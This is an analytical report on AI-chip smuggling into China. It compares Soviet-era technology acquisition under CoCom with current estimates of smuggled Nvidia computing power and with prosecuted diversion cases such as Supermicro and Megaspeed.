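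Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones think this literature is too pessimistic about what governments can do. They argue that scholars have been too quick to compare illicit networks with flexible modern firms, and have neglected how hard it is for people in hiding to trust others, coordinate and stay secure. For example, the bombers who attacked Madrid in 2004 ran into police informants when they tried to recruit members and buy weapons, according to an article from the University of Cambridge. The danger of dealing with strangers gives established smugglers an advantage over newcomers, but also makes it risky for them to replace anyone they lose.

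A larger difficulty in applying the research to a repeal is that most of it concerns networks that a government is attacking without removing the reason they exist. Milward told KGOU that the capture of the Mexican trafficker Joaquín Guzmán would not reduce the flow of drugs because American demand had not changed, and that governments must deal with the problems that produce dark networks as well as the networks themselves. For chips, the underlying problem is that Chinese companies want more computing power than they can buy legally. Milward's reasoning therefore suggests that smuggling would survive a crackdown, but not that it would survive a repeal that let those companies buy what they want. If anything, it supports the arbitrage view in that case.

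### Whether a chip-smuggling network is expensive to build

The entry-and-exit model predicts that chip smuggling will persist after the rules change only if setup costs are large compared with yearly margins, smugglers can't recover those costs by leaving, and their contacts stay useful as one generation of chips replaces another. Some margin must also remain after the change, because smugglers would eventually quit if they earned nothing.

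One objection to this view is that front companies are cheap to set up. If a smuggler needs only a company name, a bank account and a plausible order form, the setup cost is near the top row of the table and an old network has almost no advantage over a new one. Iran's experience partly supports this objection. *Iran's mafia networks have defeated US sanctions*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, reports that some experts think sanctions fail because Iran's front companies and criminal partners re-form after each hit. Networks that can form this quickly would remain a problem while controls were in force, but they would have little reason to continue afterwards.

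The usual reply is that a smuggler needs more than a paper company, which costs little to set up. The smuggler also needs a supplier willing to part with scarce servers, a freight handler who won't look too closely, and a buyer willing to pay millions for goods without a normal warranty. *Illuminating the Role of Third-Country Jurisdictions in Sanctions Evasion and Avoidance (SEA)* (2023) finds that evasion is more likely to pass through countries that have the commercial capacity and logistics to handle the trade, and where citizens of the sanctioned country can easily do business. If paper companies were enough, evaders would have less reason to concentrate in such places.

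Dubai offers some evidence for this view, but it is not conclusive. When Washington tightened its sanctions on Iran in the 1990s, the main effect seemed to be higher profits for Emirati traders, according to *Busted Sanctions*. If anyone could have entered the business cheaply, competition should have reduced those profits. But many American and Iranian firms came to Dubai in the same period, so the lasting advantage may have belonged to the city, with its port and its traders, more than to any particular network.

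Trust also matters in illegal markets where buyers and sellers meet online. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, used records of 16,847 exchanges among 7,295 users of a drug market to simulate ways of disrupting it. When an attack could reach only a small part of the market, removing the most central members deterred less trade than removing many weakly connected users or flooding the market with misleading signals. Removing central members was effective when done on a large scale. The result for misleading signals suggests that traders rely heavily on being able to judge whom they are dealing with, which a new front company does not provide.

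Known chip cases give mixed evidence on how hard a smuggling network is to build. Dealers in China advertise openly, and a college student reportedly managed to trade in six chips, so selling a few there can't require much of a network. Large supplies are harder to get. The alleged $2.5 billion diversion involved Supermicro's own employees, and a smuggler can't gain contacts like that just by registering a company. The setup cost probably rises steeply with the size of the operation. If so, small dealers would enter and leave the market as the price gap changed, while a few large suppliers would have networks worth preserving. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the cost of building a chip-smuggling network.

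A distributor that sells servers legally already has suppliers, customers and freight handlers, so it can begin diverting chips at little extra cost. This supports the objection that entry is easy. But the same firm can stop diverting chips when a control ends and keep those contacts through its ordinary sales at no extra cost. If the control came back, the firm could start again sooner than a newcomer.

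## The view that a determined state keeps its suppliers in business

A government that wants chips for its own laboratories or weapons designers can pay whatever they are worth to its programmes, because it does not have to resell them at a profit. A smuggler with a government customer may therefore carry on after commercial buyers have left the market. On this view, a smuggling network lasts as long as a state wants the goods and protects the people who supply them.

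A government could keep a network in business cheaply. In the earlier example, an existing network needs a margin of $2 million a year to stay open, and a new one costs $4 million to set up. If looser controls cut the margin to $1.5 million, the network would close unless a government paid it $500,000 a year. Three years of payments would total $1.5 million. Ignoring interest, that is less than the expected cost of rebuilding if the chance of needing the network again is greater than three in eight.

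*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that large-scale smuggling should be expected, first because China has a long record of smuggling American technology, which has rarely led to penalties. C4ADS likewise credits China, rather than particular traders, with a "sustained and adaptive ability" to acquire restricted chips. Neither presents evidence that Beijing runs the trade. The Soviet Union did run its own technology smuggling, and its records show how such a system works.

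### CoCom, the Western control body

From 1950 to 1994, Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in Paris. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) explains that CoCom was not based on a treaty. Members kept lists of atomic, military and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), and a government needed every other member's consent to allow a sale of the more sensitive items.

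Each member government did its own licensing and policing, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored the rules. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of about $500,000 a year. Traders could also divert goods through countries outside CoCom, such as Austria, Sweden and Switzerland.

### The Soviet shopping list

In 1970 the Soviet leadership created Directorate T, a KGB unit for collecting scientific and technical secrets, whose field officers were known as Line X. Gus Weiss, then a White House official, suspected a coordinated plan but had only anecdotal evidence. One Soviet visitor to Boeing, for example, had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

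Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the material that Line X brought in, provided the proof. Under the code name Farewell, he gave French intelligence some 4,000 KGB documents, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about them in July 1981. According to Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, the documents named more than 200 Line X officers and set out what the programme had obtained and its remaining targets.

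The fullest public figures are in the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The CIA probably wrote it. In a covering note released as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the agency's deputy director for intelligence said the recipient might find the "graphics and style familiar".

Soviet weapons designers in 12 industries requested particular Western documents or equipment. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK, its Russian initials) compiled the requests into a list and set money aside for them, including more than $3.5 million for one American torpedo, the MK 46. It then divided the requests among the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), other Soviet agencies and the East European spy services. The ministries later reported how useful each acquisition had been.

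The 1985 assessment gives these annual figures for the early 1980s:

- The VPK issued more than 3,500 requests, and collectors met about a third of them.
- It set aside about half a billion rubles, equivalent to $1.4 billion in 1980.
- Collectors obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents, most of them unclassified.
- More than 5,000 military research projects benefited.

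Weiss gives a much higher success rate, saying Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requests. The two figures may be compatible, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors met a third of the open requests every year, they would have met about 70 percent of any year's batch within three years (1 − (2/3)³).

The number of requests grew by about 15 percent a year, even as Soviet engineers learned to copy what they received. They copied Intel's 8080A processor and kept its part number, but Western companies went on producing newer designs. A state with a domestic substitute may therefore keep buying foreign technology, if only to learn what to copy next.

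The Farewell documents also helped the West attack the network. The CIA used the shopping list to supply Line X with faulty goods, and Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss writes that the heart of Soviet collection "crumbled and would not recover". But *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies report by an expert panel with access to classified evidence, found no overall change in Soviet efforts during the late 1980s. The panel is the more reliable source because it reviewed evidence up to 1990, and Weiss had proposed the sabotage operation himself. Its finding strongly supports the idea that a state can replace the people it loses, though the panel also doubted that the Soviet effort had narrowed the West's technological lead.

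### Brokers who worked for Moscow

The VPK mostly wanted single examples to study or copy. A separate programme, run by the foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services, bought equipment in bulk for Soviet factories. This programme is the closer parallel to AI chips, which are most useful in the thousands. Over about ten years, the programme obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment. The US Department of Defense knew of over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that had taken part in diversions.

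Many of the Soviets' suppliers were independent traders who worked for a fee or commission and arranged the buying and shipping themselves. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one time had more than 75 firms and delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983. The Soviets paid such traders well, though not extravagantly, and most of the traders had no commitment beyond one contract or a series of them.

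Moscow therefore seems to have kept its brokers by giving them regular work, and there is little sign that it paid them to wait, as in the $500,000 example. It also made small Western firms dependent on legal Soviet orders over several years, so that they found it hard to refuse an illegal request. Such a relationship could easily outlast a loosening of controls, because the legal orders would continue.

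The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* argues that the more lenient embargoes of the 1970s helped the KGB set up a network of front companies. Under the arbitrage view, looser controls should have reduced smuggling. The decade is only a partial test, though, because the most powerful computers remained barred and there was still plenty to smuggle, much as there was when Washington allowed exports of the H20 but not the Blackwell chips.

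### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet submarines

The most notorious Soviet purchase was of machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Moscow sought them after John Walker, an American sailor in a different spy ring, sold the KGB naval secrets showing that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise.

In 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, provided the computers to guide the machines. According to Wrubel, the companies negotiated five contracts in 1981, covering the equipment, five years of servicing and finder's fees for Wako Koeki.

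Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four milling machines, each two storeys high, that could cut a propeller along nine axes at once. CoCom barred exports of machines that could cut along three or more. The company told Japanese officials that the machines could cut along only two and would go to a civilian plant in Leningrad, but they went to a shipyard there. It also sold the Soviets four smaller propeller-making machines in 1983.

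Moscow seems to have paid roughly the ordinary price for the first four machines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts their cost at $17.4 million, or about $4.4 million each, and Wrubel cites a catalogue value of $4 million to $5 million for the same model. The break-even formula assumes a smuggler who has to buy the goods first. A manufacturer can profit from an illegal sale without a price gap, because its ordinary price already includes a margin.

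The Soviet Union did not protect its suppliers. By one account, a Wako Koeki employee exposed the deal after failing to blackmail the companies. By another, the Pentagon worked it out from clues that included quieter submarines. Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees, and the government banned the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company. Tekmashimport had negotiated in Moscow, out of reach of Western police.

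### What ended Soviet demand

The Soviet system lost its main customer when the Russian government ran out of money for weapons. With fewer weapons to design, designers presumably had much less use for a list of technology to acquire. The government's budget plan in January 1992 cut spending on arms purchases by 87 percent, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. The Moscow Times' *A Plan to Tame the Economy's Biggest Beast* puts the fall in state defence orders at 80 percent or more over three years. Kuznetsov's *The Military-Industrial Complex and Russian Development* describes an electronic components plant where military work fell from 85 percent of output in mid-1991 to 5 percent in November 1993.

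CoCom operated throughout this collapse. Its 17 members agreed to close it only in November 1993, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the body that replaced it. Russia joined the new body (Arms Control Association, *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, 1997). The day before CoCom closed, the United States lifted its restrictions on most commercial computer and telecommunications exports to Russia, Eastern Europe and China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Moves to Simplify Overseas Technology Sales*.

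This order of events fits the state-demand view, since the buyer's budget collapsed before the controls ended. But the need to smuggle was already shrinking, because CoCom had lifted its controls on most personal computers in 1990 and Soviet buyers could legally get some goods from non-member countries. The case therefore cannot show which change mattered more.

Some of the demand survived too. The SVR, which succeeded the KGB in foreign intelligence, reportedly cut its staff by 30 percent but kept collecting scientific and technical information, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Years later, as new sanctions mounted, President Putin suggested that the SVR support Russia's technological development (The Record's *Fears grow of Russian spies turning to industrial espionage*). The National Academies panel also worried that officers from disbanded East European services would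 keep working as freelancers, though it thought this might be short-lived. Suppliers can also find other governments to serve, as the nuclear smuggling network around Pakistan's A. Q. Khan did.

### What Beijing tolerates, buys and directs

Claims that the Chinese state is behind chip smuggling can mean that officials tolerate the trade, that state bodies buy from it, or that the government directs it by deciding what smugglers should obtain. There is good evidence that officials tolerate it, limited evidence that state bodies buy from it, and very little evidence that the government directs it.

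China visibly tolerates the trade in restricted chips. Reselling them is legal there, although a dealer who imports one under a false description could break Chinese customs law. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, many with photographs.

Official tolerance lowers a smuggler's running costs but brings in no money. If the price gap closed, a smuggler whom officials only tolerated would go out of business like any other.

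Purchases by state-linked bodies could make more difference. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most with government or defence ties, bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. That is far below CNAS's low estimate of 10,000 chips smuggled in 2024, but C4ADS could count only chips named in public records. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts, so a supplier might accept little profit on them to win the larger order, as Western firms did in trade with the Soviet Union.

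A laboratory may have wanted faster hardware, so these purchases do not show that anyone in Beijing asked for the chips. But buyers with military ties are the most likely to be refused an H200, so they could keep buying from smugglers even after that loosening of the controls.

Proof that a state directs the smuggling would look something like the VPK's list, with officials assigning requests and money to suppliers. Nobody has published such a list for AI chips. Unclear ownership at importers such as Megaspeed in Singapore may justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove state direction. The lack of proof doesn't rule out state direction either. When Weiss and a few colleagues suspected a Soviet master plan in the 1970s, other officials told them there was no evidence of one, but the Farewell documents later proved Weiss's group right. That history is a reason to keep looking, but it isn't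 evidence of what Beijing is doing.

### Profit-seeking middlemen and Beijing's import limits

The known chip-smuggling cases mostly involve middlemen who work for profit and need no encouragement from a government. Chinese sellers have told reporters that they use several distributors and overseas shell companies, and an industry executive told The Economist that banned Nvidia chips sell at a markup of 30 to 50 percent.

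Supporters of the state-demand view can answer that Mueller and Toshiba Machine also worked for profit while supplying the Soviet state, so a middleman's profit motive doesn't show who the buyer is. But commercial demand explains most of the Chinese trade well enough, because private companies had good reason to buy smuggled Nvidia chips. CNAS itself points to Nvidia's better performance, larger supply and more mature software, and reports that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips.

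Beijing's own import limits are harder to reconcile with this view. China turned away legal supplies of Nvidia's H20 to favour domestic chips, which a government desperate for Nvidia hardware would be unlikely to do. Beijing might, however, want civilian companies to buy Chinese chips while its weapons laboratories continued to get the best foreign ones. The VPK similarly bought Western equipment partly to make Soviet industry less dependent on it. Such demand could keep a few specialised suppliers in business, but it would probably not sustain a trade in tens of thousands of chips a year.

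If Chinese customs officers enforcing the limits seized ordinary dealers' shipments but regularly let through those bound for military laboratories, that would be much better evidence of state protection than anything now public.

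## How large and how organised chip smuggling to China is

Which of the three views best fits chip smuggling depends partly on who the smugglers are. A trade run by a few people with rare contacts should respond to a rule change differently from one made up of hundreds of small dealers. Because smugglers hide their shipments, nobody has directly counted the chips or the people involved. Analysts start from what police, reporters and customs officers have found, then estimate how much went undetected.

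### Two ways to estimate the total

In the fullest estimate, Epoch AI puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained another 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up about 20 percent of China's computing power at the low end of the interval, 35 percent at the median and 57 percent at the high end.

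Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from evidence about diversion and once from evidence about resale, because nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold.

The diversion estimate starts from cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI left out attempts it knew had failed. It then lowered the total because some allegations will turn out to be false and some diverted chips won't have reached China, and raised it by much more to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed.

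The last step depends on the detection rate, the share of smuggled computing power that shows up in a known case. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that three-quarters of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range, along with half of the chips missing from the Singaporean company Megaspeed and everything in the other cases. That comes to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reporting is 80 percent, which reduces the figure to about 150,000. Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

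| Detection rate | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's diversion model gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate reproduces almost all of that range.

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25 percent, based partly on research that puts the rate at about 25 percent for tax evasion and about 33 percent for corporate fraud. It considers these better guides than drug smuggling because detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment. An investigator who catches a repeat offender can often trace earlier deals. This seems reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI gives the top of its range as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note.

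The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and a month later The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips, both figures near the middle of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, they would sell 120,000 a year in total.

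A few large dealers could raise that total considerably. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025, so Epoch AI allows for much larger dealers in that period. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find, and adds the rest to its estimate.

The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI gives the diversion model more weight when it combines the two, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure because both models include a few very high totals, which pull up the average of the two.

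### Other estimates and the customs records

CNAS made the main earlier estimate, a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024. It modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, which order large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chip designers and send some of them to China. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips provided 10 percent of the AI training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

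Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three sets of medians:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total H100e through 2025 | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

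The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. All of the estimates also rely on a small number of press investigations. If reporters overestimated how many dealers were really selling chips, every figure in the table would probably be too high.

The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, because they assume different mixes of older and newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, so better chips account for slightly more of the growth in computing power than additional chips do.

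CNAS also tried to estimate how many chips were on sale. In the online listings it found, sellers who gave a quantity claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total stock equal to about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers might be advertising the same servers, or servers that neither has yet.

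Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on reporters or dealers. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a September 2026 Epoch AI analysis, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

This $3.2 billion mirror-trade gap runs in the opposite direction from the one Fisman and Wei found between Hong Kong and China, where traders were hiding goods from Chinese customs. Someone smuggling AI servers in 2024 had good reason to hide them from Malaysian officials and American investigators but little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, so such smuggling would produce a gap in this direction.

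The Supermicro case gives a rough way to convert the $3.2 billion gap into chips. Epoch AI equates $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers with 141,000 H100e, or about $17,700 each. At that price, the gap would be about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the median total. If the importers declared black-market prices, 1.5 to 2 times as high, it would be 90,000 to 120,000 H100e. Either estimate would be large for one country, but adding it to Epoch AI's total could count some servers twice, because many may belong to schemes already on its list.

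Some of the gap may also have innocent causes. The two customs services might classify servers differently, or China might record Malaysia as the source of goods that only passed through a Malaysian port. Juniewicz concludes only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

Seizures in Malaysia show that at least some exporters there give false descriptions. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they stopped a second shipment, declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia. Together they were worth roughly $25 million, less than 1 percent of the gap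 for the previous two years.

### What prosecutors allege and what defendants admit

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. The list mixes court cases with press reports, and the evidence behind the entries varies a great deal:

| Case | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | US indictment and one guilty plea |
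| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Imports compared with Nvidia's inventory |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Allegations in Singapore |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Allegations in Singapore |
| A dealer called "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 | Press report |
| A dealer called "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 | Press report |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea agreement |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | US case |

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people in the Supermicro case: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the company in the indictment, but journalists have identified it as Supermicro.

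The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the scheme that prosecutors allege. Liaw and Chang had executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. The conspirators gave Supermicro's compliance staff false documents to support the orders. Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them and send them to China. When Supermicro's auditors came to check on the servers, the conspirators allegedly showed them non-working replicas, and they allegedly tried to do the same with Commerce Department inspectors.

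The widely quoted figure of about $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of those servers reached China, including at least $510 million worth shipped there between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the total reaching China was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

The national estimate depends heavily on which figure is used and on allegations that no court has yet tested. If only the $510 million worth had reached China, the Supermicro entry would fall from 141,000 H100e to about 29,000. Leaving out Megaspeed as well would reduce the whole list to about 60,000, and a detection rate of 25 percent would then imply a total of about 240,000, below Epoch AI's interval. That total is surely too low, since reaching it requires assuming that a two-year scheme sent nothing to China outside a few weeks.

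On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The plea is strong evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or whether the other defendants are guilty. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro said in March that the defendants had broken its rules and that it was cooperating with investigators.

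The Megaspeed entry began with an inventory discrepancy. The company, which rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia found servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have gone to China, or they might have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China. Megaspeed describes its business as lawful and has said it is holding an internal inquiry.

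On 8 December 2026, prosecutors announced a new indictment that linked Megaspeed to the Supermicro defendants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive, as a new defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. Shao allegedly paid for servers and arranged their shipment to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and Shao is a fugitive.

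Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the fullest account of the link. In late February 2025, Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. According to prosecutors, Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Supermicro's checks, and Liaw asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead. Liaw allegedly told Sun in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that some of the servers contained Blackwell chips. At eight chips per server, the alleged order would have been more than four times the size of the whole Hao Global case.

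The new indictment also adds to the evidence that buyers with military ties use smugglers. Prosecutors allege that the customers in China included a conglomerate linked to the Chinese military. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the Justice Department told reporters that one of Shao's own companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar. If prosecutors prove this, it will show that a supplier to the Chinese military took part in the trade. The published allegations contain nothing about whether any official asked Shao to do so.

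The remaining cases are much smaller. Hao Global's 1,776 H100s would fill 222 servers and Janford Realtor's 400 A100s would fill 50, compared with Epoch AI's figure of about 10,000 servers for Supermicro. The Hao Global figure is among the best supported on the list because a plea agreement is evidence that the chips reached China.

CNAS reports that authorities in Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. That sum matches the combined value of Epoch AI's entries for Li Ming ($140 million) and Aperia ($250 million). The charges are for fraud, so prosecutors may not have to prove where the servers ended up.

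A few days after the first Supermicro arrests, the FBI arrested three people in a separate case. They had allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million and signed false statements that the equipment was not going to China, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI. An order is weaker evidence than a delivery, so adding all 750 servers to the total for China would be a mistake.

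### Three routes to the end user

Court cases reveal more about the people who divert chips from the supply chain than about those who end up using them. For a September 2026 study, C4ADS looked for the users by searching Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. It identified three pathways by which restricted chips probably reach users in China.

The first is direct purchasing by universities and research institutes. The 56 chips that C4ADS found were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. In one example from C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate with state links. In another,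 Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s (an older data-centre chip) and ten gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal.

These look like ordinary purchases by institutions that needed a few processors for a project. Some of the chips may not have been recent contraband, since a reseller could be selling A100s imported before the first controls in October 2022. C4ADS's evidence is stronger on how casually Chinese institutions buy restricted hardware than on how it got into the country.

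The second pathway is transshipment. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 per shipment, close to the price of a single server. The total is less than half a percent of the Malaysian mirror-trade gap.

A careful smuggler would leave the chip's name out of the paperwork, so the 50 shipments probably come from the least careful smugglers. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low.

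The third pathway runs through companies whose owners are hard to identify. C4ADS's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware and has a web of owners who may have ties to China. This evidence differs from that for the first two pathways because C4ADS found reasons to suspect the company but did not trace particular chips to China. The December indictment makes the suspicion more plausible, but its allegations are also unproven.

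### How the schemes worked as organisations

The known cases fit CNAS's division fairly well. Some smugglers bought modest numbers of chips through small firms, while others used a company that could plausibly need thousands of servers.

The Supermicro scheme was large and needed people in many positions. It began around October 2023, according to the March indictment, and the conspirators were allegedly still preparing replicas for an audit almost two years later, in August 2025. Servers passed through Supermicro's Taiwan facilities, Company-1, a logistics firm and one or more brokers with Chinese customers before reaching users in China. Company-1's executives had to place orders they knew to be false, and the logistics firm had to repack the goods. Any of these people could have gone to the authorities, and recruiting new ones would have been difficult.

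Insiders seem to have mattered most. Liaw was a director and senior vice president for business development, and Chang ran part of the Taiwan office. Employees in such positions can learn when servers will become available, help an order through internal approval and find out why compliance staff have blocked a customer. A front company without such contacts would have to wait for servers like other customers. Prosecutors say that in July 2025 Liaw told Shao that Supermicro was starting to accept orders for Nvidia servers and urged Shao to order 256 of them quickly.

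Gaining that sort of access is probably the largest part of the setup effort that the persistence view depends on. But a smuggler who relies on two or three insiders loses the supply if the company fires them or the police arrest them. The contacts in China might remain, but someone would have to find new insiders at Supermicro or another server builder.

Smaller schemes can work without an accomplice at the manufacturer. "William", one of the dealers on Epoch AI's list, arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company, which was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia. A broker handling such an order needs a buyer with money and a convincing place to install the servers. One vendor told The New York Times about much smaller orders, of 200 or 300 chips (25 to 38 servers) at a time.

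These two kinds of smuggler probably trade with each other, since dealers in China commonly use several distributors. The Financial Times found that Supermicro servers were popular on the black market in 2025, including at Gate of the Era. Epoch AI could not tell how many of those servers came from the alleged Supermicro scheme and how many from smaller smugglers who bought them elsewhere. If the large schemes supply most of the small dealers, the trade has far fewer independent sources than its many shops and listings suggest.

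### Whether the schemes belong to one network

The two largest cases looked separate until December 2026. Epoch AI noted in April that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different companies, and that Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Nvidia and another server builder, Aivres. That may still be right, but the new allegation is that Liaw and Sun worked with both customers, and that Shao connected them to Megaspeed.

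The alleged dealings with Megaspeed are also the best available example of a chip-smuggling network adapting after a route was closed. Supermicro's compliance staff blocked Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw and Sun allegedly found a Japanese company to buy in Megaspeed's place, and by early April Liaw was thanking Shao for "bringing big business". In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to, but in July Liaw allegedly asked Shao for more orders.

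If the allegations are true, these relationships outlasted two attempts by suppliers to cut off a customer, which supports the claim that smugglers with established contacts can replace a blocked buyer within weeks. But the allegations give little evidence of what happens after a control ends, because buyers in China still wanted the chips and paid well for them. Smugglers would have looked for another route under the arbitrage view too.

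The smaller cases provide much less evidence of a common network. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, finds the same route, using shell companies and false paperwork, in four federal cases brought since 2025. But smugglers facing the same rules will often arrive at the same methods, or read about them in the news, so a common method does not show that they know each other. A broker, bank account or warehouse that appeared in several cases would be better evidence. The published accounts of Hao Global and Janford Realtor do not connect either firm to Liaw, Sun or Shao.

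Court records are also a poor source of evidence for such connections. American prosecutors usually use labels such as Company-1, Broker-1 and Owner-1 for people and companies they have not charged, so the same broker could appear in two indictments under different labels without outside readers knowing. Prosecutors also select messages that help prove a conspiracy among the defendants, which makes the defendants look closely tied to one another and leaves out their dealings with everyone else.

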